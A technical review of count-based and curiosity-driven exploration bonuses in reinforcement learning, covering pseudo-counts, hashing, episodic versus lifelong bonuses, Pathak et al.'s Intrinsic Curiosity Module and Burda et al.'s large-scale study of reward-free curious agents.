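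The agent's success also depended on learning partly from the Monte Carlo return, the total reward it actually received up to the end of the episode. This return updates the value estimates for every step of the path at once, rather than one step per trip. Without it, the agent still explored far more than one with no bonus, but its value estimates soon deteriorated and its score fell. The score also depended on the learning algorithm. With the same kind of bonus, A3C averaged only 142 after 200 million frames, or 1,127 if losing a life did not end the episode. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) later reported a score of about 5,000 after 200 million frames with the stronger Rainbow agent, though pseudo-counts lowered the score in most easy games.

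In their A3C experiments, Bellemare and colleagues compared bonuses of 1/√N, 1/N and the prediction gain, log ρ′ − log ρ, across 60 games. All three did about equally well at 50 million frames, but 1/√N was ahead at 200 million. This agrees with Kolter and Ng's theorem, although nobody has extended the theorem's conditions to neural networks playing Atari.

### Other ways to estimate a count

In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) replaced CTS with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images much better. With it, DQN reached a higher maximum score than with CTS in 52 of 57 games. But a neural network trains best at a constant learning rate, so its prediction gain does not shrink as the counting formula assumes. They therefore multiplied the gain by 0.1/√n, where n is the number of training steps so far, and replaced negative gains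 with zero. After a million steps, a frame whose prediction gain is 1 has a pseudo-count of about 10,000, compared with 0.6 under the unadjusted formula. The bonus thus depends on how long training has run as well as on the novelty of the frame.

Hashing requires less computation. A hash function turns each state into a short code, and the agent counts codes instead of states. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, used SimHash, which computes k randomly weighted sums of the pixels and keeps only the sign of each, so that similar images tend to share a code. They added a bonus based on these counts to TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. The average score rose from 2,869 to 4,683 in Frostbite and from 121 to 263 in Venture. In Montezuma's Revenge it stayed at 0, and rose only to 238 when the code came from a hand-designed summary of the colours in each part of the screen. Tang and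 colleagues attribute such shortfalls partly to TRPO, which does not reuse past experience and so learns little from a rare reward.

More recent work tries to avoid density models. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, criticize these models as sensitive to their settings and tied to real counts only under strong assumptions. Their method extends random network distillation (RND), in which a network learns to predict a number that is always the same for a given state. In their version, the number is drawn afresh from a fixed bell curve at each visit to a state. The best prediction after n visits is the average of the n draws, and its expected squared distance from the true mean is the variance divided by n, so the error reflects how often the state has been visited. Fang and colleagues use the squared distance itself as the bonus, so even with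 perfect training it shrinks as 1/n, the rate that Kolter and Ng found too fast in the worst case.

### New in this episode, or new ever?

The counts so far last for the whole of training, but a designer can also reset them at the start of each episode. Suppose the right-hand end of the eight-square corridor is empty, and reaching it ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the discounted bonuses on the first trip to the right total about 4.7, compared with 1 for the coin. With lifelong counts, the total on the nth trip is about 4.7/√n, so by the 22nd trip the coin is worth more (leaving aside any bonus for the coin's own square). If the counts reset each episode, every trip to the right is worth about 4.7, so the agent never returns to the coin.

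*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) gives an example in which resetting the novelty bonus each episode prevents success. An agent faces several corridors, only one of which ends in a reward, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one. A per-episode bonus is the same for every corridor, so the agent has no reason to switch. A lifelong bonus shrinks in whichever corridor the agent keeps choosing, until another becomes more attractive.

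Lifelong counts fail when the environment changes between episodes. If an agent has often visited the top left corner of earlier maps, that corner no longer earns much bonus, even if the goal is there in today's map. Henaff and colleagues tested lifelong and per-episode bonuses on MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks. In MultiRoom the agent must cross several rooms with lava walls to reach a goal, in Corridors it must find the exit among dead ends, and in KeyRoom it must fetch a key and open a door. The lifelong bonus was 1/√n, and the per-episode bonus was 1 on the first visit in the episode and 0 afterwards. The table gives the average reward over five runs. Agents with no bonus earned close to 0.

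| Task | Number of maps | What the agent counts | Lifelong | Per-episode | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | Positions | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| MultiRoom | 3 | Positions | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| MultiRoom | 10 | Positions | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| MultiRoom | New each episode | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors | 1 | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| KeyRoom | New each episode | Messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
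| MultiRoom | New each episode | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

Multiplying the two bonuses gives a reward of 1/√n, but only on the first visit in each episode. The product came close to the better of the two bonuses in every task, so it is a reasonable choice when the designer does not know how much the maps have in common. Adding the bonuses works less well, probably because the lifelong bonus shrinks during training while the per-episode bonus does not, so the per-episode bonus comes to dominate the sum.

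Henaff and colleagues found the same pattern on images, where they replaced the counts with learned estimates. The lifelong bonus did well in Montezuma's Revenge, where the map never changes, and poorly in Habitat, a simulator that puts the agent in a different building each episode. The per-episode bonus had the opposite results. The product of the two bonuses nearly matched the lifelong bonus in Montezuma's Revenge but fell short of the per-episode bonus in Habitat.

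### Who decides which states are the same?

In MultiRoom, the lifelong bonus scored 0.00 when the agent counted positions and 0.99 when it counted the messages that the game displays, although the dungeons were of the same kind and changed just as often. A position means something different in each map, but "The door opens!" is a sign of progress in all of them. The per-episode bonus fell from 0.87 to 0.59 when the agent counted messages instead of positions. Which bonus scored higher therefore depended on what the designer chose to count.

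Using a hash function also means choosing how fine the codes are. Tang and colleagues tried several code lengths, adjusting β to keep the average bonus about the same size. In Frostbite, a code of 256 signs gave the score of 4,683. A code of 512 signs gave 1,117, worse than no bonus, because it changed with trivial details of the image, so every state looked new. In Venture, though, 512 signs gave the best score, and 16 signs, which allow only 65,536 codes, gave 0.

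They also built a hash by hand for Montezuma's Revenge, reading the room number, the player's position and the state of some objects directly from the console's memory. With this hash, the agent averaged 5,661 points after 1,000 rounds of training. When they added the positions of the enemies in the first two rooms, the average fell to 1,672. The agent could now collect bonuses by staying at a safe distance while the enemies moved, so it had less reason to enter other rooms, even though the enemies' positions seem relevant to a player who has to dodge them. Replacing those positions with random numbers lowered the average less, to 3,112.

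Using a density model also means choosing which frames count as similar, but the choice is harder to see. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that the model determines this similarity and that they did not study how. In CTS, similarity depends on the pixels. Picking up the key in Montezuma's Revenge changes only a few pixels, but it lets the player open a locked door.

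## How does Pathak et al.'s curiosity module work, and what did it show?

A designer can also measure novelty without counting anything. A network called a forward model predicts the next state from the present state and the action, and the agent receives a bonus that grows with the prediction error. The bonus is large in places the agent has never been, where predictions are poor, and fades as repeated visits make them accurate. Researchers usually call this kind of bonus curiosity.

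### Predicting the next screen

The most direct forward model predicts the next image pixel by pixel. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, tried this on Atari games and found that most time steps earned nearly the same bonus, much as they do when an agent counts visits to raw images. They therefore compressed the images first with an autoencoder, a network that learns to squeeze an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. Their forward model predicted the next image in compressed form. If e is the squared error of a prediction, their bonus was

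β·e/(e_max·C·t)

where e_max is the largest error so far, C is a constant and t is the number of steps taken. Because of the division by t, the bonus fades even if the predictions never improve.

They added this bonus to DQN and trained it for five million steps on each of 14 games. The best score in Seaquest rose from 2,106 to 4,472 when the autoencoder kept training alongside the agent. In Bowling, DQN had settled on knocking down six pins per frame. The forward model soon predicted that outcome well, so the agent earned a larger bonus by trying other release points, and its score roughly doubled. In seven of the 14 games, the agent learned faster with the bonus than with ε-greedy, Boltzmann exploration or a third method. In Montezuma's Revenge the score stayed at 0.

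In Q\*bert the bonus lowered the score from 4,649 to about 3,300. The background changes colour after the first level, and the forward model could not adapt quickly, so almost every state again earned the same bonus. An autoencoder has to reproduce the whole picture, including a background colour that does not affect the game. Stadie and colleagues also acknowledged that their bonus treats every error as a gap in the model's knowledge, which is correct only if the environment is deterministic.

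Pathak and colleagues illustrate that last problem with an agent watching tree leaves move in a breeze. Suppose a pixel shows leaf (1) or sky (0) at random, each half the time. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. A thousand such pixels add 250 to the error of every frame, however long the model trains. An unexplored corridor may earn a larger bonus on the first visit, but that bonus shrinks with each visit. The bonus for watching the leaves doesn't shrink, so the agent ends up in front of the tree. Schmidhuber had proposed in 1991 to reward improvement in the predictions instead of error, but Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure that improvement.

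### Which changes should count?

Their alternative is to predict only part of what the agent sees. They divide everything that can change the agent's observations into three kinds:

- things the agent controls
- things it cannot control but that can affect it, such as a car with another driver
- things that it does not control and that do not affect it, such as the leaves

Pathak et al. argue that good features represent the first two kinds and ignore the third. A designer could write such features by hand for each game, but they wanted a method that learns them.

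Pathak et al. train an inverse model, a network that infers which action the agent took from the images before and after it. To tell a left turn from a step forward, the network has to represent how the walls moved across the view. Leaves blowing in the wind don't help it infer the action, so training doesn't push the network to represent them.

By the same reasoning, training does not push it to represent the car. An approaching car does not reveal which action the agent took, even though the agent may need to get out of its way. Pathak and colleagues write that the features have no incentive to encode anything the agent's actions do not influence, which includes the second kind of change as well as the third. The features may still encode the car, for instance because the agent's own turning shifts the car's position on the screen. But the task does not directly train the features to make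 the division that Pathak and colleagues set out to achieve.

### One step of the module

Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) runs beside the policy and computes the bonus. *RLeXplore* (2024), which collects implementations of such bonuses, describes ICM as the first curiosity method to succeed in deep reinforcement learning. That is a little hard on Stadie and colleagues, but ICM became the standard version. Suppose that the agent was in state s, took action a and is now in state s′. The module then does the following:

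1. The encoder turns each state into a list of 288 numbers, its features, written φ(s) and φ(s′). Each state consists of the latest frame and the three before it, in grey and shrunk to 42 × 42 pixels.
2. The inverse model takes φ(s) and φ(s′) and gives a probability for each action. Its loss L_I is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the action actually taken. With four actions, guessing evenly costs 1.39, and giving the right action 90% costs 0.11.
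3. The forward model takes φ(s) and the action a, and predicts the features of the next state. Its prediction is written φ̂(s′).
4. The module compares the prediction with the actual features φ(s′) and pays the bonus.

The forward model's loss is half the squared distance between the two lists of features,

L_F = ½·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

and the weighted bonus is the same quantity times the bonus weight:

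β·r_int = (β/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

In an example with only two features, the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the actual features are (0.6, 0.2). The errors are 0.4 and −0.3, so the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and the agent receives a bonus of 0.125β. If more training halves both errors, the squared distance falls to 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625, a quarter of what it was. Because the errors are squared, the bonus shrinks faster than they do, and a few large errors can outweigh many small ones.

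The policy and the module learn at the same time, by minimizing

−λ·E[Σ r] + (1 − w)·L_I + w·L_F

Here E[Σ r] is the expected sum of rewards, bonus included, and λ = 0.1 sets how much the policy's learning counts relative to the module's. The number w = 0.2 divides the module's training between its two losses, so the inverse loss counts four times as much as the forward loss. (The paper's own symbol for w is β, which has nothing to do with the bonus weight.)

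Both losses are necessary, and in the published version of the paper both train the encoder. If only the forward loss trained it, the encoder could give every image the same 288 numbers, which would make the predictions perfect and the bonus zero everywhere. The inverse loss prevents this, because the agent's action cannot be worked out from identical features. Recent systems that learn to predict their surroundings still use inverse models for this purpose. According to *CF-JEPA* (2026), one such system, *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), added an inverse model specifically to prevent this collapse.

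Pathak and colleagues also keep the policy's training signal out of the forward model. The policy learns to increase the total reward, which includes the forward model's error. If the signal reached the forward model, training could increase the reward by making the model's predictions worse.

### Finding the vest

The main test was the search for the vest on the nine-room Doom map. Pathak and colleagues made the task harder by moving the starting point, without changing the reward. They compared A3C alone, A3C with ICM, and A3C with a version of ICM that predicts pixels and has no inverse model.

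| Setting | Starting point | A3C alone | Pixel version | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dense" | One of 17 places, at random | Learns slowly | Learns more slowly than ICM | Learns fastest |
| "Sparse" | 270 steps from the vest | Fails | Learns about as fast as ICM | 100% success |
| "Very sparse" | 350 steps from the vest | Fails | Fails | Perfect score in 66% of runs |

The distances are for an agent that takes the best route. The "sparse" row is good evidence that a curiosity bonus helps, since the learning algorithm and the task were the same with and without it. It isn't evidence for the inverse model, because predicting pixels worked equally well there. Pathak and colleagues suggest this may be because an agent with a fixed starting point sees the same wall textures at the start of every episode, which makes the pixels easier to learn. In the "dense" setting, with 17 starting points,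 the pixel version did worse.

The case for learned features therefore depends mostly on the "very sparse" setting, and the paper describes three runs per algorithm. A 66% success rate presumably means that two of the three runs succeeded. That result would occur 19% of the time if the true success rate were 30%, and 14% of the time if it were 95%. The experiment shows that ICM can solve the task, but gives little evidence of how reliably it does so.

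The paper also compares ICM with VIME, which rewards the agent for steps that teach it most about how the environment works. In the "sparse" setting, ICM averaged a 100% success rate, compared with 46.1% for VIME and 0% for plain A3C. But VIME ran on TRPO, which reached 26.0% without any bonus, so the two methods differed in learning algorithm as well as bonus. Pathak and colleagues took the VIME and TRPO results from *EX2* (2017), a paper by Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine, in which agents saw 32 × 32-pixel colour images and started in the room furthest from the vest. This fits the "very sparse" setting better than the "sparse" one, so VIME may have been tested on the harder task. The ICM paper's comparison also omits the best bonus in *EX2*, based on a network that learns to tell new states from old ones, which averaged 0.788 on that paper's version of the map, compared with 0.443 for VIME.

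Other groups have since repeated the Doom experiments. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, reimplemented ICM with PPO and got results similar to the published ones. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2019), in *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module*, used the original code. Their ICM agents reached the vest in both of the harder settings, although performance sometimes dropped afterwards. The pixel version again succeeded only in the "sparse" setting, and so did a version whose encoder kept its random starting weights. This suggests that training the features on actions helps when the goal is far away. Both groups used three runs per method, as in the original.

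Brunner, Fritsche and colleagues (2018) had more mixed results in *Using State Predictions for Value Regularization in Curiosity Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a small maze seen from above, with a goal 30 steps away, ICM made A3C learn much faster. In a larger maze with the goal 50 steps away, ICM did not find the goal within the training time, but a variant that shared its encoder with the policy did. In the "sparse" Doom setting, ICM learned faster than the variant.

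Brunner and colleagues also tracked a related agent's prediction error during training. It fell in the mazes but hardly at all in Doom. Curiosity is supposed to work because familiar places stop earning a bonus. If ICM's error also hardly fell in Doom, that explanation accounts for only part of its success there, and the ICM agent may also have benefited because some rooms stayed harder to predict than others.

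### White noise and random bonuses

Pathak and colleagues tested whether ICM ignores irrelevant changes by replacing a fixed 40% of the agent's view with white noise. In the "sparse" setting, ICM still achieved a perfect score according to the paper's text, but succeeded "most of the times" according to the graph's caption. The pixel version did much worse than it had without the noise.

A rough calculation shows why this kind of noise weakens a pixel-based bonus. In a 42 × 42 image, the noisy region contains about 706 pixels. If each takes a random shade between 0 and 1, the best prediction is 0.5 and the average squared error is 1/12, so the region adds about 59 to the error of every frame. Suppose that in a new room the prediction for each of the other 1,058 pixels is off by 0.1, which adds about 11. The bonus in the new room is then only 18% larger than in a perfectly familiar one, where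 it would be zero without the noise.

The noise was the same everywhere, though, and the agent could not change it, so it could obscure the difference between new and familiar rooms but not draw the agent to any particular place. The leaves in the breeze are a harder case, because the agent sees them only if it goes to the window and stays there. The experiment did not include a distraction like that, or one the agent could switch on itself.

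Pathak and colleagues also tested whether the content of the bonus matters, because any extra reward might help by changing a policy that had stopped improving, even if the reward had nothing to do with novelty. They replaced the bonus with random numbers, trying many settings of three distributions. None of these agents reached the vest in the "sparse" setting. This is convincing evidence that the prediction errors carry useful information, though it does not show what that information is.

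### Mario without a score

In Super Mario Bros., the agent learned only from the curiosity bonus, with no reward from the game, and still got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, even though the game didn't penalize it for dying. Pathak and colleagues suggest that dying sends the agent back to a stretch it already predicts well, so it can keep earning the bonus only by surviving. This depends on the design of Mario's levels, which run in one direction and reveal new scenery only if the player stays alive and keeps moving.

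The agent did not get past a pit 38% of the way through the level. Jumping over it takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that gets the sequence wrong falls in and dies. The agent earns no bonus for the scenery beyond the pit until it has crossed, so it has to find the right sequence largely by chance, as in the ten-step corridor.

In Doom, too, an agent trained without any reward from the game learned to walk along corridors and sometimes crossed the whole map within one episode. The published evidence is five maps coloured by the rooms visited, three for the curious agent and two for an agent that moved at random and often got stuck against a wall.

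### Taking the skill to new levels

To test whether the agent had learned something general about exploring or had memorized one map, Pathak and colleagues moved the policy from Mario's first level to the next two, still with no reward from the game. In some tests they left the policy unchanged, and in others they continued training it on the new level. They also trained new agents from scratch for comparison.

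| Level | Policy | Training on this level | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From scratch | 1.5 million iterations | 711 |
| 2 | From Level 1 | None | 32 |
| 2 | From Level 1 | 1.5 million | 466 |
| 2 | From scratch | 1.5 million | 400 |
| 2 | From scratch | 3.5 million | 456 |
| 3 | From Level 1 | None | 319 |
| 3 | From Level 1 | 1.5 million | 98 |
| 3 | From scratch | 1.5 million | 12 |
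| 3 | From scratch | 5 million | 42 |

Without further training, the policy almost failed on Level 2 but did well on Level 3. Level 2 takes place at night, while Level 3 looks much like Level 1 but has a different layout and different enemies. The agent's skill therefore seems to have depended on the look of the screen as much as on the layout and the enemies.

Further training solved the problem on Level 2. Pathak and colleagues stress that the transferred agent then beat an agent trained from scratch for longer than the transferred agent's two training periods combined. The averages, 466 and 456, are too close to show this, since each has a standard error of more than 30. The share of attempts that got past a distance of 600 gives better support, at 43% for the transferred agent and 28% for the agent trained from scratch.

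On Level 3, further training cut the agent's average distance from 319 to 98. The agent could not get past one point in the level, and it already predicted the stretch before that point well. It therefore received almost no bonus, and its policy slowly deteriorated as training continued. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. When curiosity is the only reward, nothing in the training objective preserves a skill after the bonus for using it has gone, so a designer who wants to keep the skill has to stop training in time or save an earlier copy of the policy.

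Curiosity can also prepare an agent for a task that has a reward. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent with the bonus alone on a different Doom map with different wall textures. They then moved it to the "very sparse" setting and trained it with the reward for the vest. It learned faster and reached a higher score than an ICM agent that started there from scratch. An agent prepared with the pixel version failed completely.

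### Beyond the two games

Two games are a narrow basis for judging a general method, and both suit this one because the layout stays the same from one episode to the next and moving forward usually brings new things into view. Savinov and colleagues tested ICM in DMLab, a simulator of three-dimensional mazes, where the layout and wall textures changed every episode. The agent received 10 points each time it reached the goal. The table gives averages over 30 runs. The last two rows are for tests without a goal and show how much of the maze the agent covered.

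| Maze task | PPO alone | PPO with ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Goal sometimes in the same room | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| Goal always in another room | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Maze with doors | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| No goal, area covered | 191 | 72 |
| No goal, agent cannot fire its gun | 217 | 87 |

ICM helped a little where the goal was hard to reach, but without a goal it covered less than half as much ground as PPO, which had no reward at all to learn from. ICM's coverage rose early in training and then declined. Coverage was low partly because the agent kept firing its gun, whose effects it could not predict, but it was almost as low without the gun. From videos, Savinov and colleagues suspect that the agent stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most. Changing mazes may also have hurt ICM, since its forward model keeps learning throughout training, and lifelong visit counts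 had failed in the same way when Henaff and colleagues changed the map every episode.

These results do not contradict the Doom experiments, which Savinov and colleagues had reproduced with the same code. They show that good exploration on one fixed map is weak evidence of good exploration in general. A large prediction error means that the view changed in a way the model did not predict, and an agent can often cause such a change without going anywhere.

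### What the inverse model lets through

The argument that ICM ignores irrelevant changes is that training does not reward its features for encoding them. This does not guarantee that the features exclude them. An encoder that starts with random weights lets some noise through, and the inverse loss removes it only if it interferes with identifying the action. The forward loss does discourage unpredictable features, but it has the smaller weight, and it also discourages features that are hard to predict only because the agent has not yet explored enough. The argument fails completely for noise that the agent triggers itself, because such noise helps identify the action.

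The features can also leave out things that matter. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) gives a simple example, with six states in a ring and two actions, one step forward and one step back. If the encoder gives the same features to states 1 and 4, to 2 and 5, and to 3 and 6, the ring of six looks like a ring of three. The inverse model still identifies every action correctly, because a step forward from either state in a pair leads to the next pair, and a step back leads to the previous one. Its loss is already zero, so training does not push the encoder to separate the states.

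This error undermines a curiosity bonus. An agent that has learned the moves from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 can also predict the features for the moves from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 6, which it has never made, so it gets no bonus the first time it makes them. Two corridors that look different but respond in the same way to the agent's movements could merge like this, and the agent would then have no incentive to explore the second.

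Later theory has concentrated on inverse models that compare states several steps apart. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) proves that an algorithm of this kind can filter out noise the agent does not control and explore successfully, provided the environment is nearly deterministic. However, *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) shows that when the environment's dynamics are periodic, no number of steps is enough to learn the right encoder. *Sensorimotor World Models*, which uses a one-step inverse model like ICM's, notes that the known guarantees do not cover its case because they assume a finite number of states, deterministic effects of the agent's actions and a preference for the simplest encoder that fits the data. The closest theoretical support it cites for one-step models is for imitation learning in a much simpler mathematical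 setting.

More recently, *CF-JEPA* uses the inverse loss to divide the features into a part the agent controls and a part it does not, instead of relying on the encoder to leave the second part out. The paper finds this more robust than the standard inverse loss.

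## What does an agent do when curiosity is its only reward?

Pathak and colleagues' Mario agent got about a third of the way through one level with no reward from the game. A year later, some of the same researchers tested how far that result extends. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward. The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong with curious agents on both sides, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of a three-dimensional maze. The researchers recorded game scores only to see how well the agents played.

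The bonus is the forward model's squared error, as in ICM. The policy learns with PPO, usually from 128 copies of the game running in parallel. Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the agent's returns vary, so an agent that predicts nearly everything well still receives rewards of ordinary size. Its behaviour therefore depends on which places it predicts worse than others.

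### Four ways to describe a screen

Burda and colleagues wanted features that are compact, sufficient and stable. Compact features use few numbers and leave out irrelevant detail. Sufficient features keep everything that matters in the game. Stable features stay the same during training, so the error does not change merely because the description of the screen has. None of the four kinds they compared is certain to have all three.

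| Features | Source | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The raw image | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random | A network that keeps its random starting weights | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Inverse-dynamics | A network trained to infer the agent's action, as in ICM | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Autoencoder | A network trained to compress and rebuild the image | Yes | Yes | No |

In a first test on Mario and eight Atari games, predicting pixels worked badly on every game. Autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and made training somewhat unstable, so the larger test on 48 Atari games compared only random and inverse-dynamics features. Inverse-dynamics features did better in 55% of the games, or about 26. Tossing a coin for each game would produce at least 26 wins about a third of the time, so this result is very little evidence that training the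 features helps.

Random features worked surprisingly well, and Burda and colleagues suggest that Atari screens are simple enough for an untrained network to preserve the information that matters. That fits the Doom result, in which Yang and colleagues found that an untrained encoder failed when the goal was furthest away. Trained features also seemed to transfer better to new levels. After training on Mario's first level, agents with either kind of features adapted well to another level with the same daytime colours, but on a night-time level only those with inverse-dynamics features benefited from the earlier training. Burda and colleagues acknowledge that two pairs of levels are too few to settle whether trained features transfer better.

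### The end-of-episode signal

In most training set-ups, the environment signals the end of an episode, and the learning algorithm counts everything after that as worth zero. An agent that never receives the score can still learn something about the game's goal from this signal. Suppose the agent receives a constant bonus of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, an agent that never dies has a return of 100, while one that dies after ten steps has a return of about 9.6. The agent therefore learns to stay alive, although the bonus contains no information about the game. With a bonus of −1 per step, it would learn to die as fast as possible. Burda and colleagues note that a constant positive reward is enough for a high score in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks.

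Squared errors are never negative, so a curiosity bonus combined with this signal also favours survival. A good score might then be weak evidence of the effect of curiosity. Burda and colleagues removed the signal for this reason, and they point out that earlier researchers had neglected the problem in experiments without extrinsic reward.

Without the signal, death is an ordinary step from the last screen of one life to the opening screen of the game, and the agent keeps collecting bonuses from there. The constant bonus of 1 now gives a return of 100 whether the agent lives or dies. A curious agent still has a reason to avoid dying if the opening is familiar, as Pathak and colleagues had suggested for Mario. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step in the part of the game it has reached, but only 0.1 per step during the 50 steps needed to get back there. Dying then lowers its return from 100 to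 about 64. If the opening were the less familiar part, dying would raise the return. In practice the agents did avoid dying, and Burda and colleagues explain this the same way.

### What the curious agents learned

The curious agent scored higher than an agent pressing buttons at random in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. Over most of training, the figures were 71% and 67%. Random play is a low standard, yet the curious agent did not beat it in about a quarter of the games. In some games, though, it scored about as well as an agent trained on the score itself.

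Breakout is one of the clearest successes. Each brick the ball destroys earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times.

When trained on 2,048 parallel copies of Mario, the agent reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. It did much better than with 128 copies after the same number of updates, but each update used 16 times as much play. The comparison shows that the learning algorithm had been limiting what the agent could achieve through curiosity, but it doesn't show that the larger version learns more from each hour of play.

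When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew longer until they exceeded a limit of the Atari emulator, which began cycling through background colours and stopped responding to the players. Against the game's built-in opponent, the curious agent's episodes also grew longer, but its score levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximizing the number of bounces rather than its score. Winning a point ends the rally, so a curious agent can become very good at hitting the ball without trying to win.

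In the robot tasks, a paddle learned to keep striking two balls, and a four-legged "ant" developed something like a walk. The evidence for the walk is a video, since the ant's usual reward measures distance along a track and is a poor test of an agent that may explore in any direction.

Burda and colleagues also combined curiosity with a sparse extrinsic reward. In a nine-room maze with a reward only in the farthest room, PPO alone never found the goal, while PPO with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time (until they added a television; see the next section). The results on five hard Atari games were less clear. The average score rose in four games and fell in the fifth, Private Eye, from 5,020 to 3,037. One of the four gains, in Venture, was from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, which is what one successful run and two complete failures would give.

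### Do curiosity and score agree?

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity and score go together because of how people design games. Designers arrange a game so that a player who improves keeps meeting something new, so an agent that looks for new things improves too. The researchers write only that curiosity and score are "perhaps often aligned" in environments made by humans.

The explanation fits Mario and Breakout, but the study did not test it. A test would need to compare games where playing well reveals new things with tasks where it does not. Survival may explain part of the result more simply. In many games, players keep earning points while they stay alive, so anything that keeps the agent alive raises its score. This explanation still depends on the designers' decision to make a player who dies start again from a familiar place.

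In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues give two possible reasons for such failures, but do not say which applies to these games: the score may have little to do with exploring, or the agent may explore inefficiently. In Ice Hockey, the score is goals scored minus goals conceded, and an agent that never receives the score has no reason to prefer scoring to conceding.

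In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) examined the agreement more directly. They recorded 100 million frames of play from each of seven agents on three Atari games. Some agents trained on the score, some on a bonus, and some on both. The table gives the average points per step over all of training for four of the agents.

| Agent | Reward in training | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
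|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | None | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 |
| ICM | Bonus only | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.0000 |
| RND | Bonus only | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.2163 |
| PPO | Score only | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 |

In Breakout, both curious agents earned more points than the agent that trained on points. In Seaquest they scored about the same as random play, and in Montezuma's Revenge the result depended entirely on the type of bonus. Matusch and colleagues also correlated the agents' scores with three measures of exploration, such as how evenly an agent's play was spread over different screens. The correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 in Breakout, from 0.22 to 0.61 in Seaquest and from 0.00 to 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge. With seven agents per game, these numbers are only suggestive, but they don't support a general rule that curiosity and score rise together.

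The same data offer some support for the idea that games reward curiosity in people. Across the three games and Minecraft, the spread of an agent's play over different screens had a correlation of 0.89 with the overlap between those screens and the ones human players saw, but only 0.54 with the score. Exploring widely may therefore resemble human play more than scoring does. Matusch and colleagues caution that they don't know what instructions the human players received.

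Success in games is weak evidence about tasks that nobody designed to be interesting. Consider a robot that packs identical boxes. Each correctly packed box looks like the last, so the bonus for packing well fades as the robot masters the job. A dropped box scatters its contents in a way the forward model cannot predict, so it earns a larger bonus. Unlike many games, the job isn't designed so that mistakes send the robot back to a dull starting point and good work opens a new room. Matusch and colleagues give a related warning that a score may be a poor measure of curiosity where, unlike in Mario, many different tasks are possible.

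### Training without a task reward since 2025

Recent experiments confirm that an agent can learn a great deal before it has a task, though how much of it is useful varies widely between environments. The broadest comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), tested 24 kinds of intrinsic reward. The agent explores for that reward alone and learns a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings respond to its actions. A second policy then practises the task inside the world model, using the task's reward but without influencing where the agent explores. This measures whether curiosity collects useful experience, whereas Burda and colleagues tested whether a curious agent happens to score.

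On 25 tasks with simulated bodies that walk, swing or balance, many of the methods performed as well as an agent trained on the task's reward from the start. In Craftax, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, the best method reached only 51% of such an agent's performance. People designed Craftax, so human design alone does not guarantee that curiosity will be enough. Keller and colleagues attribute the difficulty to achievements that build on one another, such as gathering materials before crafting a stone pickaxe.

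Curiosity still prepared agents well for Craftax. After 500,000 further steps with the task's reward, an agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch needed about six times as many steps to reach 15.8. Never Give Up multiplies a per-episode bonus by a lifelong one, a combination that Henaff and colleagues had found to be a safe choice. Methods based on prediction error or uncertainty were the strongest group overall, and predicting the world model's own features worked slightly better on average than predicting the features ICM trains specially.

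The ranking of methods depends on whether researchers measure how widely an agent explores or how much its experience helps with later tasks. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward an agent for reaching states from which its future is hard to predict. With no task reward, their agents covered more ground in mazes than ICM or RND agents and unlocked more achievements in Craftax. A simulated humanoid also learned to leave a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall. But when Keller and colleagues tested a version of this reward as preparation for later tasks, its average gain was 0.8%, compared with 12.8% for ICM.

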